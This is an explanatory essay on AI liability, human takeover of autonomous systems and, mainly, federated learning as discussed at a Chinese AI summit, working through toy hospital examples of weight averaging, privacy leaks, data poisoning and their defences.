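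The law doesn't always assign liability to whoever has control. In *The Price of Autonomy*, Pasquale explains that the legal doctrine of "competent human intervention" has tended to shift liability from the makers of medical devices to the professionals who use them. He argues that makers of defective tools should also pay for their negligence, but that patients should have to prove it. That could be very difficult if the evidence is inside a neural network.

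A patient may also be harmed even though the surgeon supervised properly and the robot had no defect. *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (Weaver, 2019), a Chinese translation of an American lawyer's work, proposes treating the AI as a legal person in such cases and compensating the patient from insurance or a reserve fund. The fund seems sensible, but lawmakers could make manufacturers and hospitals pay into it without making the AI a legal person.

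The philosopher Fang Hongqing (2026) offers a good general rule in *如何让人工智能可信？*: responsibility should follow the real division of abilities. A doctor may let AI read a scan but remains responsible for the diagnosis, and the last person to use a system should not take all the blame for it. The rule is hardest to apply at Levels 3 and 4, where surgeons have the authority to step in but may lack the skill. Yang and colleagues warned that basic surgical skills might decline as robots did more of the work. Surgeons who rarely suture may be unable to repair a bad suture, even though they are still the easiest people to blame for it.

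### Can people take over in time?

The retrospective's call for robots to stop and hand over to people appears to be Leiphone's own commentary. It comes straight after a mention of Zhang's talk, but Leiphone doesn't attribute it to him. The same is true of the remark, after the passage on Yang, that more autonomy is not always better.

The warehouse robot can safely stop, but stopping is riskier for a surgical robot halfway through suturing or a car in the fast lane of a motorway. A robot also has to detect a problem before it can stop, and it is most likely to miss one in unfamiliar situations, which were Zhang's main concern.

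In his paper, Sifakis warned about automated cars handing control to the driver. On the scale used for driving automation, a Level 3 vehicle watches the road itself but may ask the driver to take over. Sifakis considered this level critical because a passive driver suddenly has to act, and he cited a recent crash involving an Uber car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation will travel about 140 metres in that time.

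Handing over is harder still with software agents, since nobody is likely to watch one closely for tens of hours. Yin said the industry still had to work out whom an agent acts for and who is responsible for the consequences. He also wanted ways to confirm agents' identities, control their permissions and trace their actions.

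## What did speakers say about data privacy?

Nearly everything known about what speakers at the summit said on data privacy comes from two talks by Yang Qiang, a machine-learning researcher. In 2016 he said that AI needs plentiful data, among other things. In 2020 he argued that banks and hospitals should keep the data they hold, and that the model should move instead.

### From big data to a moving model

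Yang was a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology when he spoke at the first summit. According to Su's 2016 digest, he gave five conditions for successful AI: a clear business model, high-quality big data, a well-defined problem, people who understand both AI and its applications, and computing power.

Privacy isn't one of the five, but Leiphone reported in its 2026 retrospective that Yang also said nobody can gather data without limit, because data are scattered among institutions and devices, and privacy, regulation and commercial interests restrict their use. He may well have said so, but by 2026 he was famous for work on this problem, and the writer could have attributed his later views to the earlier talk.

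In 2020 Yang, by then chief AI officer of the Chinese online bank WeBank, gave a talk on federated learning, which Leiphone sums up in the slogan 数据不动模型动 ("the data stay put and the model moves"). He was thinking mainly of finance and medicine. The only account of the talk found so far is a few lines in Leiphone, and it is unclear whether speakers at the summit returned to the subject in 2021.

Yang had already spoken at a seminar on federated learning and privacy that the CCF (2019) reviewed that March, alongside researchers from JD.com and the AI company 4Paradigm and a partner in a Beijing law firm. In May 2020, Yang and several WeBank colleagues published a textbook. 环球网 (2020), a Chinese news site, reported that Gao Wen, one of the summit's founders, had written an endorsement for it, and that its authors had all helped develop FATE, WeBank's federated learning software. Yang was therefore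 recommending a method that his employer was building products on, which is a reason to check his claims about privacy.

Yang, who now works at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, has continued to speak about federated learning. He gave a keynote on it at a workshop in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the university's *Prof. Yang Qiang gave an in-depth presentation on federated learning* (2025).

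### Why banks and hospitals don't pool their data

In *GDPR, Data Shortage and AI*, a set of slides from another event, Yang argued that most uses of AI have only small datasets. Law firms that review contracts typically had 10,000 to 20,000 labelled examples, and lenders had only about 100 examples of large loans. At a 5% default rate, 100 loans include five defaults, far too few to learn to recognize a bad borrower, and ten banks together might have 50.

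Yang described sharing the data as "difficult, impossible or immoral". The law in his title is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018. It requires a legal basis for using personal data and restricts sharing the data or reusing it for a new purpose.

Yang's WeBank colleague Chen Tianjian named the Chinese laws in a similar talk, *基于联邦学习新技术连接数据孤岛* ("Connecting data islands with federated learning"). He listed the seventh and ninth amendments to China's Criminal Law and a set of rules on scientific data. He said that the law now held whoever controls the data responsible, that individuals could face criminal penalties, and that detailed rules for each industry called for users' authorisation and regulators' approval. China's general Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, more than a year after Yang's talk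 at the summit.

Companies would keep much of this data separate for commercial reasons even if no law required it. A bank that gives its loan records to a rival also reveals who its customers are.

### How federated learning works

In the basic version, several hospitals and a central server repeat four steps:

1. The server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
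3. The hospitals send back their adjusted models, or just the changes, and keep the records.
4. The server averages what it receives and sends out the result as the new shared model.

The average gives more say to hospitals with more records:

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the weight (an adjustable number in the model) that hospital *k* sends back, *n*ₖ is the number of records it trained on, and *n* is the total number of records. A large model has billions of weights, and the server averages each one this way.

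Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital by multiplying a severity score by a single weight, *w*. The server starts with *w* = 2. The best fit is 3.0 for Hospital A's 1,000 records and 2.2 for Hospital B's 3,000. The server then averages the two weights in proportion to the number of records, so the new *w* is (1,000/4,000) × 3.0 + (3,000/4,000) × 2.2 = 0.75 + 1.65 = 2.4. Both hospitals now have a model based on 4,000 patients without having shared any records with each other.

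If both hospitals have a similar mix of mild and severe cases, pooling the records would also have given 2.4. But suppose Hospital B treats sicker patients, so that its average squared severity score is twice as high. Least squares, the usual way of fitting such a model, gives those patients more influence, and the pooled answer would be about 2.31. Repeating the four steps would still give 2.4, because each hospital would find the same best fit every time.

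The hospitals could fix this by making only one small adjustment in each round before averaging. The shared weight would then move gradually towards 2.31, but this would take many more rounds of communication. Cui Chenggang (2021) described experiments on this trade-off in a set of seminar slides, *联邦学习的参数更新方法*. In one experiment, a tenth of the data holders took part in each round, and each made five passes through its own images before replying. The model reached the target accuracy in far fewer rounds than it did with averaging after every small step.

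Cui also covered a later variant, FedProx, which penalises each holder's copy of the model for moving too far from the shared one. This limits how far the copies drift apart, but it can't remove the differences between two very different hospitals. Fan Jianqing of Princeton, who also spoke at the 2020 summit, said that financial data contain little signal and change over time, and that methods borrowed from other fields may not suit them. That is a reason to expect similar trouble in banking, though Leiphone doesn't connect his remark with Yang's talk.

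### When the holders know different things

The two hospitals are an example of horizontal federated learning, in which the data holders record the same features of different people. In vertical federated learning, they record different features of the same people. For example, a bank may record a customer's income and debts, while an online shop records what she buys.

Yang (2022) recommended the vertical form for work across industries, but pointed out that it adds features while reducing the sample size. If the bank has 10,000 customers, the shop has 50,000, and 2,000 people use both, the two companies can train only on those 2,000.

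The averaging formula doesn't work here, because averaging the bank's weight for income with the shop's weight for purchases would be meaningless. Instead, each company calculates its part of a customer's score, and the parts are added together, usually under encryption. The companies must first find out which customers they share. Chen's slides show an encrypted matching step for this, which can hide the other customers but usually reveals the shared ones to both sides. That may be harmless for a bank and a shop, but an insurer that matched its list with a psychiatric clinic's would learn something very private before any training began, namely which of its customers were patients there.

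Chen also gave WeBank's own figures from its projects. A joint model for a bank and a regulator caught 15% more money-laundering cases, and one for a bank and an internet company improved credit-risk predictions by 7%. The slides don't make clear what the 7% measures, or how well the same bank would have done with a better model trained on its own data. The figures are some evidence that the method was useful, but they don't show that it kept the data private.

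### Does it keep the data private?

In 2021 seminar slides on a documentation site for FATE, Yang wrote that the secure computation built into federated learning "can prevent any info leakage", whether of the data or the model.

Cui noted that the basic version uses neither encryption nor added noise, so someone who intercepts the weights may learn something about the records behind them. Encrypting the connection would hide the weights from an eavesdropper but not from the server, which has to read each hospital's weights to average them.

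Even the one-weight model can reveal patient data. If Hospital A had trained on a single patient, its weight of 3.0 would be that patient's stay divided by his severity score, so anyone who knew the score could work out the stay. With 1,000 patients, the weight is a kind of average and reveals little about any one of them. But a model with millions of weights can store much more, including details of unusual patients, and researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates alone.

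A dishonest participant can also spoil the model for everybody. If Hospital A sends a weight of 11 instead of 3.0, the average jumps from 2.4 to 4.4. It could do subtler damage by sending its real weight of 3.0 but falsely claiming to have 9,000 records, which would raise its share of the average from a quarter to three quarters and move the average to 2.8. A saboteur could have a commercial motive or be an outsider who has broken into one hospital's computers.

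Both problems were already known when Yang spoke at the summit. Feng Ji of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures had warned about poisoned data and eavesdropping nine months earlier in the newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily, 2019). Two months after the summit, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) described three types of attack by malicious insiders in *Survey of Security and Privacy in Federated Learning*.

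### The defences and what they cost

Chen and colleagues reviewed three defences: secure aggregation, added noise and homomorphic encryption. Their survey is six years old, so readers can't use it to identify the best attacks or software of 2026, but the defences' main drawbacks follow from how they work.

Secure aggregation gives the server the total without revealing what each hospital contributed. Hospital A multiplies its weight by its number of records and gets 3,000, while Hospital B gets 6,600. They secretly agree on a random number, say 5,000. A adds it and sends 8,000, and B subtracts it and sends 1,600. The server adds these to get 9,600, then divides by 4,000 records to get 2.4, as before. (Real systems choose the random numbers so that the masked figures look completely random.) But if B's connection fails after A has replied, the 5,000 doesn't cancel out, so the system needs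 a way to recover.

But Hospital A also receives the result. It can multiply 2.4 by 4,000, subtract its own contribution of 3,000 and divide by B's 3,000 records to get B's weight of 2.2. Secure computation can't prevent this, because A uses only its own data and the answer it was supposed to get. Yang's claim is therefore too strong, at least when the participants see the finished model. They could keep the model encrypted too, but its predictions would still reveal some information, and each prediction would take more computation. With hundreds of hospitals, A could learn only the combined weight of the others, which is much less worrying.

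Each hospital adds random noise to its weight before sending it, so that nobody can tell from the result itself whether a particular patient was in the data. The noise makes the result less accurate, especially for small groups. If the noise is typically about 0.2, the average of our two hospitals will typically be off by about 0.16. With a hundred hospitals of equal size, most of the noise cancels and the error is about 0.02.

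Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted weights without decrypting them. This takes much more computing, and in some common schemes a 32-bit weight becomes several thousand bits long, though engineers can pack many weights together. If the server has the decryption key, the hospitals still have to trust the server.

Hiding the updates makes sabotage harder to catch. A server can reject Hospital A's 11 if it receives the number itself, but not if the number is masked or encrypted. Hospitals can attach cryptographic proofs that their weights are within an agreed range, but this takes still more computing and doesn't catch false weights within that range. Any limit will also sometimes exclude an honest hospital whose patients really are different. Yang's 2021 slides list protection against poisoning as another built-in feature of federated learning, but a system can't fully provide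 both this protection and hidden updates without such drawbacks.

### Consent, purpose and who benefits

Even if all the defences worked perfectly, they would only control who sees the data. A patient who gave her records to a hospital for treatment may not want them used to train a commercial model, and keeping them in the building doesn't address that objection. Under the GDPR, training on personal data counts as using it, wherever the training takes place. If she withdraws, the hospital can delete her records, but their influence on the shared weights remains until somebody retrains the model or finds a way to remove it.

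How data is used matters at least as much as whether it stays secret. Chen gave the example of a joint model that an insurer and an internet company use to set prices, which he said could offer personalised prices to over 90% of customers. The insurer may never see anyone's browsing history, which stays with the internet company, but a customer whose browsing suggests poor health could still pay more because of it.

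Fan Lixin, an AI researcher at WeBank, told 科技日报 that he hoped for an alliance of institutions in which those that contribute data are rewarded by those that use the results. In the example above, Hospital B might reasonably ask for three times as much as Hospital A, since it supplied three quarters of the records. The 4,000 patients would get nothing directly, although some might benefit from better predictions the next time they were ill.
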